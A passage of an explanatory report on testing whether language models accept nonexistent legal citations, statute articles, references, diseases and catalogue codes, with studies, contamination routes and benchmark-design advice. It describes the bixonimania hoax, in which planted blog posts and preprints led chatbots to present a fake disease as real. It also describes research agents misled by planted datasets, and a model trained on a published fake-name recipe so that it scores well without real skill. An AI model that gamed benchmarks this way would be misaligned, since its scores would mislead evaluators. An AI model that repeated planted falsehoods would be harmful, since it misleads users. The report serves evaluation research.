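According to the documentation, the database holds 18,119,492 citations. One case can have several citations, so this isn't a count of cases. *Mohawk*, for example, is also at 558 U.S. 100. When the service began in April 2024, Lissner put the total at nearly ten million. Some of the roughly eight million citations added since then are probably for new decisions, but a citation that a tester treated as nonexistent because of a 404 in 2024 may have a match today. The service doesn't cover statutes or law journals.

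### Real cases that the lookup misses

In 2025 Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist, tested LawDroid's CiteCheck AI for LawNext. The tool, which relies on CourtListener, marked all the invented cases in the brief from *Mata v. Avianca* as invalid. Ambrogi then uploaded an appeal brief of his own with a few fake citations added. The tool caught the fakes, but it also rejected real cases that had only a Westlaw number, giving the same message as for the invented ones, that CourtListener's database didn't contain the citation.

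The tool marked some other real cases invalid because of abbreviations. In one, Ambrogi had written "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where the database had "United States Department of Justice". The tool scored the two names as 71.7% similar, below its 80% threshold.

Ambrogi didn't mind these false alarms, since a lawyer who gets one can look the case up by hand. In a test of language models, the false alarms would put real cases on the list of nonexistent items.

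CourtListener had no match for 2,854, or about 10%, of the 27,949 different citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT. Most of the unmatched citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers, so a tester can avoid most of the problem by using only citations to printed reporters.

Even paid databases don't always settle whether a citation exists. The researchers couldn't find a few citations from the old briefs on Westlaw, such as "715 F. Supp. 270 (D.R.I. 2010)", but weren't willing to call them nonexistent. They made these optional in their scoring, so leaving them alone didn't affect a model's score. This is a sensible way to treat any item whose status is uncertain.

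Canada would be an easier place to build a test because it has one free national database, CanLII, which is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. But the Princeton paper *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that CanLII doesn't allow automated access by AI agents, so a tester might have to check each item by hand.

### Invented cases in *Large Legal Fictions*

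Dahl and colleagues carried out the first large study of legal hallucinations, putting more than 800,000 questions to four models from 2023. In their best-known result, GPT-4 hallucinated at least 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Those figures cover only wrong answers about real cases, since all 14 main tasks used real cases, including the task of saying whether a case existed.

Two further tasks combined real cases with false premises. The researchers asked about a dissent by a judge who hadn't written one in the first task, and about when the Supreme Court had overruled a case it never overruled in the second. Only one task, in the online appendix to *Large Legal Fictions*, used cases that don't exist. The researchers combined plausible names with the right reporter for each court, as in "*SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, 656 F.3d 262", and asked whether the case was real.

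The table combines the appendix's results for invented cases with the main article's results for real ones. It covers questions asked without worked examples and adds selectivity.

| Model | Invented appeals cases accepted | Real appeals cases denied | Selectivity | Invented trial-court cases accepted | Real trial-court cases denied | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.4% | 23.7% | 72.9 points | 6.6% | 17.4% | 76.0 points |
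| GPT-3.5 | 79.9% | 0.3% | 19.8 points | 96.8% | 0.1% | 3.1 points |
| PaLM 2 | 67.4% | 2.5% | 30.1 points | 70.6% | 1.6% | 27.8 points |
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 15.7% | 84.3 points | 0.0% | 24.0% | 76.0 points |

GPT-3.5 said "yes" to almost everything, as the researchers concluded. Their claim that GPT-4 and Llama 2 simply tend to deny that any case exists, real or fake, is less convincing, because Llama 2 accepted 84% of the real appeals cases and none of the invented ones.

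Llama 2 denied that any of the real cases existed when the prompt began with three worked examples. The researchers didn't try that prompt on invented cases. The model's apparent ability to tell real cases from invented ones can therefore depend on the prompt.

GPT-4 and Llama 2 could have achieved their high selectivity scores without having learned which cases exist, by rejecting invented cases whose names looked wrong. The real appeals cases went back to 1895, and few can have involved a company with a name like SolarFlare Technologies. Real cases with equally modern names would have made a harder comparison.

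GPT-4 did much worse on the false dissents. It accepted the premise for 84.2% of the appeals cases, but accepted only 3.4% of invented appeals cases when asked whether they existed. The gap resembles the one between existence questions and presupposing questions in PhantomBench. The comparison is imperfect because the dissent questions named real cases and real judges. The researchers never asked who wrote the opinion in *SolarFlare*, which would have tested a presupposing question about a nonexistent case.

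Llama 2 almost never accepted a false dissent, but many of its replies wrongly denied that the case or the judge existed. The researchers counted these replies as successes because the model had not described the dissent. Under the measures used here, they would be false rejections of a real case. A grader that checks only for a denial would not distinguish them from replies that correctly deny the dissent.

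### Commercial research tools

Legal publishers offer AI tools that search their databases before answering, and some have advertised them as free of hallucinated citations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three such tools with 202 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The table gives rounded results from the version published in 2025.

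| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | About 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | About 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 17% |

Only 22 of the questions had a false premise, and the premises were mistakes about what the law says, so these aren't rates for nonexistent cases. The tools were most accurate on these 22 questions, partly because Magesh and colleagues also accepted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources, which they didn't do for other questions.

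The researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 case that a different judge decided. The researchers think the search picked it because one party was named Luther and the short opinion used the word "judge" nine times.

CourtListener's lookup returns a 404 when nothing matches, but a similarity search returns the closest documents, so a language model may base its answer on a real document about something else. The citation to *Luther v. Locke* would pass an existence check, so a vendor can truthfully promise that every linked citation is real even when a cited case doesn't support the answer. Someone has to open the record to check whether it does, as with real pathways that the genes don't support.

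The tests took place between March and May 2024, and both companies have since released new products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for that reason, and reports that both companies disputed the findings. It also describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court criticized a lawyer in April 2026 over briefs prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The briefs cited only real cases, but some of the quotations were false.

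### Testing the checkers

Liu and colleagues first measured how often models write false citations themselves. They gave 92 drafting requests, modeled on real court filings, to eight versions of ChatGPT that had each been the free default. They checked more than 8,000 citations against CourtListener and Westlaw. A citation counted as false if no case matched it or if its case name and citation number belonged to different cases.

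About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models cited lesser-known cases than GPT-3.5 did, but this probably doesn't explain the increase, because the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and included the release with the lowest error rate. The researchers tested only free default models, so the trend may not hold for the strongest ones.

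The main part of the study asks whether AI can catch such errors. The researchers took 1,000 excerpts from genuine appeal briefs and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements about cases that language models had written for Dahl and colleagues, after checking each one by hand. The full set contains 1,107 errors of five kinds:

- 158 nonexistent citations
- 189 names that don't belong to the cited address
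- 177 wrong pincites
- 167 quotations with a word or two changed
- 416 false statements of what a case decided

Five models worked through 390 of the excerpts as agents. They could take up to 30 steps, searching CourtListener and the web, reading opinions and deciding what to do next. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8. The last column of the table covers 132 real citations that CourtListener's lookup couldn't find.

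| System | Nonexistent citations caught | Wrong names caught | Wrong pincites caught | Real but unlisted citations flagged as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 19% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 100% | 97% | 51% | 62% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 94% | 84% | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 84% | 84% | 26% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 49% | 19% | 46% |

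Gemini 2.5 Flash caught every nonexistent citation, but it also flagged two thirds of the real ones that the lookup missed. It applied the closed-world assumption to an incomplete list. GPT-5 more often kept looking. When a lookup for *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, returned a 404, GPT-5 searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the case. It confirmed 40 of the 132 citations from other sources and left 33 undecided.

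Claude Code had the fewest false alarms because it often searched for the case itself when the citation number produced no match. However, finding a case called *Walters v. Benedict College* doesn't show that 2006 WL 644442 is its number.

The perfect scores in the first column overstate how well these systems detect nonexistent cases. The researchers made sure the planted citations were false by using reporters that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". A checker can reject these without knowing anything about the volume or page. A citation to a real reporter and a page in the middle of an opinion would be much harder to reject. The percentages also suggest that the test included only about 31 nonexistent citations, so 100% and 94% differ by two citations.

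Wrong pincites were hard for every system, partly because about a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Claude Code's 4% is still surprisingly low next to GPT-5's 53%, given that both could search CourtListener and the web.

Across all five kinds of error, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. Claude Code caught 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained one. A law clerk might prefer either system, depending on whether missed errors or wasted searches are worse. GPT-5 used up its 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, and running out of steps caused more than a third of its misses that the researchers analyzed.

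The agents also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made years earlier. One brief cited 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659, and another cited 624 F.3d instead of 642 F.3d. Testers can use these mistakes as models for near misses because they show how people miscopy citations, by getting one digit wrong or swapping two. Testers still have to look up each altered citation, since it may belong to another case.

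### Articles that a law does not contain

It is simpler to confirm that a citation doesn't exist for statutes than for case law, because anyone with the official text can see that a law with 43 numbered articles has no Article 57. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) uses this to compare the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, with its Saudi counterpart. The GDPR has 99 articles and is very widely covered on the web, while the Saudi law has 43 and is much less familiar.

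Alrajeh wrote 60 questions about each law, in Arabic and English. Eighteen of the 60 were trap questions with no matching article in the law, such as which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach. That deadline is real, but it appears in separate regulations. The test, run in July 2026, covered Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super 120B. Every prompt allowed the models to answer that there was no such article or that they were unsure.

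The models took that option 89.3% of the time on the GDPR traps and 50.0% of the time on the Saudi traps, where nearly all the other replies named an article. The language of the question made almost no difference.

All three models knew the GDPR far better than the Saudi law, naming the right article for 94% to 100% of ordinary GDPR questions and 7% to 40% of Saudi ones. They still didn't abstain more often on the Saudi traps, which is evidence against the idea that models become cautious when a subject is unfamiliar. Knowing most of a law probably makes it easier to recognize what isn't in it.

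The two sets of traps weren't equally hard, though. The Saudi set included questions about deadlines found only in the regulations, and models named an article in six of nine replies to these. It also included a question about Article 32, which a later decree repealed, and two of the four replies described the article's contents. Without those 13 replies, the models still gave a false answer to about 45% of the Saudi traps, so the harder questions don't explain the gap between the two laws.

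Four replies are too few to show how models treat repealed articles in general. The scoring is also debatable, because it counts any description of Article 32 as a fabrication, even one that matches the repealed text. A tester would need the old text as well as the current one to separate outdated answers from invented ones.

The study is small because limits on free accounts let Alrajeh collect only 372 of the 720 planned replies, including just 55 from Gemini. The trap percentages correspond to about 50 of 56 replies for the GDPR and 31 of 62 for the Saudi law, and many of those replies answer the same question, put in another language or to another model. The 39-point gap is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain. The test also has a single option for "no such article" and "unsure", which has the same drawback as "NA" in the test of bacterial names.

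A reader without the law at hand would have little reason to doubt the wrong answers. Models gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for 91% of their fabricated citations. When they cited the wrong Saudi article for a question that had an answer, 40% of their choices were within three articles of the right one. They never used the GDPR's numbers in the 15 replies where that would have been the obvious mistake.

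### Scholarly references

Fabricated references also appear in scientific papers. An audit published in *The Lancet* identified 4,046 among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000. Another audit covered 111 million references. Such audits count fabricated references in published papers, after authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to remove them, so they can't show how often a model invents a reference or accepts one that a user made up. The DOI, a code that publishers register for an article, is the most useful identifier for testing this directly. An unregistered DOI gives the test an item that clearly doesn't exist. A reference without a DOI may still be real, because many older articles and books never received one. A fabricated reference may also carry the DOI of a different paper, just as a false legal citation may point to a different case.

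## Contamination of tests by training data and the web

A registry can prove that the star number HIP 31077 is unused, but the number may not remain a good test item. If a tester publishes a list of unused numbers, a later model may train on it and deny that HIP 31077 exists without having learned anything else about the Hipparcos Catalogue. Researchers call it contamination when test items, or text about them, are in a model's training data or in what it retrieves.

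Leaked text raises scores on most benchmarks because it contains the right answers. But text about a nonexistent entity may describe it as real, which lowers scores.

### Four routes

The table compares each kind of contamination with the result a model would get on names that nobody had written about.

| Route | Example | False acceptance rate | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trains on a published list that labels names as fake | A paper describes *Mycobacterium ferrum* as an invented bacterium | Too low | Too high |
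| Text treats a fake name as real | A blog post describes the symptoms of an invented disease | Too high | Too low |
| A model with web search finds the benchmark's own page | A search for "entermolecule chemistry" leads to PhantomBench | Too low | Too high |
| The registry later issues the name | HGNC approves a gene symbol that a tester had recorded as unused | Too high | Too low |

The first route requires the label to leak along with the question. If only questions such as "What is the visual magnitude of HIP 31077?" leak, the effect could be the opposite. Ferrando and colleagues found that an internal signal for familiar names makes a model less likely to refuse, and seeing HIP 31077 many times might be enough to make the name familiar.

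*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides the third route into levels. At the lowest level, the search results include web addresses that reveal a benchmark's name or question numbers. At the next, the model finds the article the question came from, and at the highest it finds the question together with its answer. Finding the source is acceptable in a registry test, since a careful astronomer would also look up HIP 31077 and find ESA's list of gaps. Finding the tester's answer file is not, so the tester should save the address of every page the model opens.

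The fourth route is a registry adding a name after the tester has checked that it is absent. Suppose a tester finds no gene with a certain LINC symbol in January, and HGNC approves the symbol in March. In September, a model with training data up to June could describe the gene correctly and still be marked as falsely accepting a nonexistent one. A model whose training data ended in February would have to invent its answer, even though a gene now has that symbol.

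### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented the skin condition bixonimania to show her students how information from the web gets into language models. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team planted two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted before peer review) in early 2024. She told Scientific American that she had expected the name to be mentioned too rarely to appear in models' answers.

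The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports an experiment in which blue light turned people's eyelids pink. It contains many clues that the experiment never happened. The participants are "fifty made-up individuals", and the funder is the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". The paper gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometers, which runs from green to red. The ending "-mania" is also wrong, because doctors use it for psychiatric conditions.

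On April 13, 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* reports that, on the same day, Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Perplexity, an AI search engine, gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000, and ChatGPT listed symptoms to look out for.

These first replies probably came from web search, not training. Kumar (2026), in *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot*, dates the fake paper to March 15, but only the first blog post appeared around then. The preprints were posted on April 26 and May 6, after Copilot's reply. A developer would have had less than a month to train a new model on the blog posts and release it, whereas Copilot could search the web immediately.

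It is also hard to tell how much the chatbots invented. The second preprint doesn't say how common the disease is, so Perplexity might have made up its figure, or it might have found it in a blog post titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?". A tester would count the reply as a false acceptance either way, although repeating a bad source is a different failure from inventing a number.

Osmanovic Thunström also described symptoms to the chatbots without naming the disease. The chatbots first suggested more common explanations, such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen. A chatbot could therefore tell someone about the disease who had never heard of it, but usually not at once.

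In November 2024 a peer-reviewed journal published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. The paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of that condition and cited the second preprint. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made models more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she didn't measure the citation's effect separately from that of the blog posts and preprints.

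ChatGPT's answers about bixonimania were still inconsistent two years after the hoax began. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that in March 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania to the journal *Nature* as probably a made-up or fringe label, then as real a few days later. *Nature* also contacted the journal that had published the study of dark circles, and that journal retracted the study on March 30. The retraction notice mentioned "one reference to a fictitious disease".

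*Nature* published its report on April 7, 2026. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024). Kumar found that many chatbots had quickly begun to answer that the paper's disease was fictional. He thought the companies had updated their databases, but web search could also explain such a fast change.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, published articles debunking false claims and then asked chatbots about those claims again. Some chatbots corrected their earlier answers, while others still made errors.

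Bixonimania is no longer a useful test item because so many pages now identify it as a hoax. A model that rejects it may only have learned about the hoax, and might still accept an invented disease that no journalist has covered. The item was also unreliable before April 2026, because most of the text about bixonimania then described it as real. A model that accepted it might have rejected an invented name that no one had written about.

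Newer systems also accept planted material. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) reports 450 runs of AI research agents. The agents drew false conclusions from planted datasets about half the time and flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs.

### Exam questions in training data

Leaks can also happen without a hoax. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, found signs that a widely used text collection contained questions from two medical tests, MedQA and MedMCQA. Their dataset, RABBITS, replaces generic drug names in the questions with brand names, such as ibuprofen with Advil. Models' accuracy fell by about 4% on average after the change, although the larger models could match brand and generic names more than 97% of the time.

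To check whether the models might have memorized the original wording, the researchers searched for eight-word sequences from each question in Dolma, an earlier release of the collection that Jung and Gonen used for PhantomBench. They found overlaps for 99.21% of the MedQA test questions and 34.13% of the MedMCQA questions.

The 99% figure probably overstates the leak. MedQA questions are often long descriptions of patients, with stock phrases such as the eight-word "is brought to the emergency department because of". If one match of that length was enough to count a question as leaked, many questions could have matched text unrelated to the test.

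Test questions that leak into training data may not raise a model's score. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on Dolma answered only 31% of the selected MedQA questions correctly, little better than guessing. Models may also handle brand names less well because they are rarer in training text, so the drop in scores after swapping names doesn't prove memorization.

A page that contains many of the tester's chosen numbers but few of the registry's other missing numbers would suggest that the test has leaked. Searching for one number alone would be a weaker check, since it would also find ESA's own list of missing numbers. Searching for eight-word sequences wouldn't work because "HIP 31077" is too short.

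### Looking for leaks in a model

Most developers don't publish their training data, so testers have to look for signs of a leak in the model's output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a direct method for base models, which developers have not yet turned into assistants. The researchers gave a model a test question, let it keep writing past the end of its answer, and checked whether it produced other questions from the same test. They counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options or context, and the reference answer all matched. Items already in the prompt didn't count.

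DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 15 of the 164 problems (9.1%) in HumanEval, a programming test, and Hy3-preview-Base reproduced 11 (6.7%). Such exact matches are strong evidence that problems leaked into the training data, but they give only a minimum for the number leaked, because a model may have learned a problem without reproducing it under these conditions.

A tester could adapt this method to star numbers by publishing a list of unused numbers between 118323 and 120000 in random order, then later giving a model the first five and letting it continue. The range contains 1,678 numbers, so a model that knew only the range would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of guessing the sixth. Even two or three correct continuations would therefore be strong evidence that the model had seen the list.

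Other methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to words. One of them, Min-K% Prob, looks at the least expected words in a passage. If the model assigns even those words a fairly high probability, it may have seen the passage before. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that this works better on exact copies than on paraphrases. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that, in earlier evaluations of modern models, the scores of passages a model had trained on were often hard to distinguish from the scores of passages it had not. A five-digit star number would give these methods very little text to work with.

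Leaks can also occur in reinforcement learning, when developers reward a model for good answers. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes Self-Critique, a method for detecting them. The tester asks the model for an answer, then for an alternative that critiques the first, and compares how uncertain the model was at each step of both answers. If the patterns are very similar, the model may be following a memorized path. A reply such as "There is no such entry" may be too short for this comparison.

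*EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result that depends on the method and on the tester's access to the model. It also recommends recording the time between a benchmark's release and the end of the model's training data. If the data ends before the release, the model can't have learned the published list in training, but it could still find it by web search.

*LeakScale* (2026) and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) address how much leaked text changes a score, which detecting the leak doesn't show.

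### Defenses

Jung and Gonen's main defense is that anyone can rerun their recipe to produce new names, so later tests don't have to depend on the published ones. Registries with large ranges of unissued numbers make this even easier. Regeneration works against the first three routes as long as the new items stay off the web, but testers must still check each new item against the registry.

Testers can also keep the items private from the start. Gallifant and colleagues didn't release their full dataset, and directed developers to a public leaderboard instead. Keeping items private makes it harder for others to find errors in them. A tester can at least publish a fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents, and release the file itself later. Anyone could then confirm that the tester hadn't changed the items after seeing the results.

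Private items also become less private with use, because testing a commercial model usually requires sending the questions to the company that runs it, and the company may keep them. The safest private items are those that no outside company has received.

A marker string is a long random code that a tester includes in every file of a benchmark. Developers who want to avoid training on the benchmark can remove any page that contains the code. If a model can complete the code from its first half, it has probably trained on one of the files. But this defense relies on developers to filter their data, and it fails when somebody copies an item without the code. A marker in the original bixonimania papers wouldn't have helped developers filter out what journalists later wrote about them.

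A dated copy of the registry shows only that a name was unused on a certain day. To guard against the fourth route, the tester also has to check the items again on the day of the test and drop any that the registry has issued since. The copy doesn't guard against the other three routes, because text about a name can appear on the web while the name remains unused.

### Comparing released and fresh items

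A tester can measure the effect of a leak by publishing some items and holding back others. Suppose a tester picks 400 unused star numbers between 118323 and 120000, randomly chooses 200 to publish with labels, and keeps the other 200 private. The tester then asks two models for the magnitude of each star, with web search turned off. The counts below are invented.

| Model | Released numbers treated as real | Fresh numbers treated as real | Gap |
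|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the release | 115 of 200 (57.5%) | 117 of 200 (58.5%) | 1 point |
| Trained after the release | 84 of 200 (42%) | 116 of 200 (58%) | 16 points |

The newer model accepted fewer of the released numbers, but chance could also produce a gap. The standard error indicates how large a gap to expect from chance:

SE = √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of released and fresh items, and p is the acceptance rate for both sets together. For the newer model, p is 200/400, or 0.5, so

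SE = √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/200 + 1/200)] = 0.05.

The 16-point gap is 3.2 times its standard error of 5 points. If publication made no difference, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one in 400 comparisons. The 95% interval for the effect runs from about 6 to 26 points.

With 50 items in each set, the same rates would give a standard error of 10 points, and the gap would be only 1.6 times that, which chance could easily produce.

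The result to report for the newer model is its 58% false acceptance rate on fresh numbers. The model hardly improved on the older one, although it appears about 15 points better on the released numbers.

A model that accepts released numbers more often than fresh ones has probably learned from text that presents the released numbers as real, or has become familiar with them without learning that they are fake. If some text labels the numbers as fake and other text presents them as real, the effects could cancel out and hide a leak.

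The random choice makes it unlikely that one set is much harder than the other. Testers checking an existing benchmark can't choose its items at random, so they have to make new ones that are as similar as possible. They then need the older model for comparison. If it also accepts fewer of the released items, the new items are probably harder, and the gap in the newer model may have nothing to do with a leak.

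The same comparison is possible for real items. Ordinary text about a real star doesn't count as a leak, because models are supposed to learn from it. But a published answer file that labels HIP 31079 as real could train a model to accept that number, which would also make the model's selectivity too high.

### When a model learns the style of fake names

Generating new fake names doesn't help if a model has learned what the fake names look like. A developer might train a model on thousands of invented drug names like "dimicillin" and reward it for rejecting them. The model could then also reject new names made the same way. Its false acceptance rates would be low for both the released and the new names, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the contamination.

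To detect this, a tester needs two more sets of items. The first contains invented names made with a different, unpublished recipe, such as changing a letter or two in a real drug name. The second contains rare real drugs whose names look as odd as the invented ones. The results below, which are invented, compare a model before and after training on the published recipe.

| Items | Before | After |
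|---|---|---|
| Fresh fake names from the published recipe, treated as real | 60% | 10% |
| Fresh fake names from the unpublished recipe, treated as real | 60% | 55% |
| Rare real drugs, denied or doubted | 8% | 35% |

In this example, the model rejects almost all the fake names from the recipe it trained on but has improved little on names from the other recipe. It also denies or questions the existence of many more real drugs, presumably because some of their names resemble the fake ones. A model that had become better at recognizing nonexistent drugs would improve on both recipes without rejecting more real drugs.

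Outsiders can rarely test a model before and after a particular stage of training, but they can use several older models to find out how much harder one recipe for fake names normally is than the other. If the older models accept names from both recipes about equally often, and a new model accepts 10% of names from the first and 55% from the second, the new model has probably learned the first recipe's style. The second recipe has to remain unpublished, or developers could train on it too.

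If every published question has the form "What is the visual magnitude of HIP 31077 in the Hipparcos Catalogue?", a model could also learn that questions in this form often contain a fake number. Asking about new fake numbers in both this wording and a different one would reveal this, provided the tester also asks about real stars in both wordings.

A model cannot learn to recognize gap numbers such as HIP 31077 by their style, because they look like the real numbers around them. Training on unused numbers above 118322 could teach a model to reject every high number. Testers could detect this by asking about the real stars numbered above 120000.

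## How the registries compare and how to build a test from them

A missing entry proves much more in some registries than in others. The table compares the main lists of each kind.

| Kind | Who issues entries | Is the list complete? | How full the range of codes is | Statuses recorded | How often it changes | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars: Hipparcos | European Space Agency | Yes | 99.9% full up to 118322 | None, but ESA lists the gaps | Fixed since 1997 | Free download |
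| Genes and proteins: HGNC, UniProt | HGNC for gene symbols, UniProt for accessions | Yes for approved symbols and accessions, no for aliases | UniProt: high for six-character accessions, very low for ten | Former, withdrawn, secondary, deleted | HGNC all year, UniProt several times a year | Free search and download |
| Bacteria: LPSN | A journal, whose list LPSN copies | Yes for valid names, after a short delay | Very low | Valid, not valid, synonym | About 1,300 new species a year | Free download |
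| Drugs: RxNorm, ATC | US National Library of Medicine, WHO center in Oslo | Yes for their own codes, no for drugs | ATC: low, with room for 100 codes in each group | RxNorm: six, from active to unknown | RxNorm monthly, ATC yearly | Free lookup; full RxNorm files need a free license |
| Court cases: printed reporters, CourtListener | Publishers of the reporters | Yes for a printed volume, no for CourtListener | Low, since most pages fall inside an opinion | CourtListener: match, several matches, unknown reporter, no match | Printed volumes never, CourtListener all year | Free account, 60 citations a minute |

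Completeness, density and statuses matter most for ground truth.

A tester has to consider completeness and density together. The main Hipparcos range contains 118,184 real stars and 138 gaps. If a tester looked for gaps in a database that lacked just 1% of the stars, they would find about 1,182 real stars missing along with the 138 true gaps, so about 90% of the items labeled nonexistent would be real. Using ESA's own list of gaps avoids this problem. Missing entries matter less for bacterial names. Almost any invented pair of Latin words is unused, so a list that lacked 1% of the real names would rarely lead a tester to mistake a real name for an invented one.

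In general, suppose that a share d of the codes a tester tries are real, and that the lookup misses a share m of real entries. Among the codes that the lookup doesn't find, the share that are real is

e = dm / (dm + 1 − d).

CourtListener lacked about 10% of the citations that Liu and colleagues took from old briefs. With m at 0.10, if half of a tester's altered citations belonged to real cases, about 9% of those missing from CourtListener would still be real (e = 0.05/0.55). If only one in 100 belonged to a real case, e would be about 0.1%. The relevant density is that of real entries near the codes the tester uses, which for ten-character UniProt accessions may be much higher than the overall density.

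Statuses distinguish withdrawn entries from codes that nobody issued. RxNorm returns a different status for each, but a 404 from CourtListener can mean several things. If a list has no statuses, the tester needs older editions to find out which missing codes once had entries.

Hipparcos numbers and bacterial names make a good first pair because anyone can download both lists, and a bacterial name contains several clues about the organism while a Hipparcos number gives a model almost no clue about the star. UniProt's six-character accessions are a poor choice because a large share of the possible codes are already assigned. Westlaw's case numbers are also a poor choice because there is no free, complete list of them.

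### Choosing the items

The tester should first save a dated copy of the registry, with its release number and download time. Saadi and Wang note that their script for collecting UniProt entries saved neither. That did little harm in a test of real, reviewed proteins, but in a test of nonexistent ones, readers could not confirm that an accession was unissued when the researchers used it.

The tester should then draw real entries at random, including both common and rare ones. For four of their five models, Saadi and Wang used the first 1,000 proteins in order of accession. That choice is easy to repeat, but those proteins may not resemble the rest. Counting appearances in a text collection, as Jung and Gonen did, works badly for codes, since even a much-studied star may rarely appear under its Hipparcos number. The number of papers about an object is a better measure of how common it is.

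Some categories may have too few common entries or too few rare ones. Jung and Gonen found only 23 election names that were common enough and no legal terms that were rare enough.

The tester then makes near misses from the real entries by changing one digit, swapping two neighboring digits or building a new name that follows the registry's rules. The tester should record the method used for each item, because results can differ greatly between methods, as Dasu and colleagues found with misspelled and invented package names. An average over several methods would depend mostly on how many items came from each.

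### Confirming that an item doesn't exist

The tester should look up every near miss in the registry and in a second source. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, did this for "skills", small files of instructions that teach an AI agent a task. They checked each name that a model recommended against an index of several registries, one of which lists more than 1.7 million skills. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the names they hadn't found, in case a skill was too new to be in the registries. They counted a name as nonexistent only if neither search found it.

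A question has to name the registry as well as the item, because a name missing from one registry may be in use elsewhere. Of the 5,669 invented skill names, 851 belonged to real Python or JavaScript packages. A general web search would have been the wrong second source for the same reason. Models recommended a skill called "visual-studio-code", and the many web pages about the program of that name don't show that anyone has published such a skill.

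The best second source is independent of the first and close to the body that issued the entries. Examples are the printed volume for a legal citation, the journal's Validation Lists for a bacterial name, and UniProt's archive of old entries for an accession. For web addresses, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) used the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, to separate dead links from addresses that probably never existed. If the two sources disagree about an item, the tester should drop it.

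The lookup program needs testing too. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, examined 15 scientific databases that AI agents can query through the ToolUniverse system. They confirmed 91 cases in which a request appeared to succeed but information was missing or altered without warning. The databases' own query interfaces caused 52, and the software that connects agents to them caused 25. The researchers designed their queries to expose suspected faults, so the total doesn't measure how often ordinary lookups fail.

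A simple check is to run some known real entries through the same program. With CourtListener, this would catch badly formatted citations. According to Free Law Project, the service returns an empty list instead of a 404 if it finds no citation in a block of text, and a tester could mistake that for proof that the cases don't exist.

### Asking and scoring

As in the star test, the tester can ask two questions about each item, one asking whether it exists and one assuming that it does. If the tester uses several wordings, every item should appear in all of them.

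One of Jung and Gonen's existence questions was "Have you heard of" followed by the name. A model could reasonably answer "no" about a real but obscure star, so "Is there a star numbered..." is better.

The tester should score four kinds of reply separately. These invented examples answer the question "What is the protein with the UniProt accession X?", where X is an accession that UniProt has not issued.

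| Reply | Category | False acceptance? |
|---|---|---|
| "UniProt has no such accession." | Denial | No |
| "I don't know which protein that is." | Uncertainty | No |
| A correct description of the protein whose accession differs by one character, with no mention of the change | Silent substitution | Yes |
| A description that matches no similar accession | Invention | Yes |

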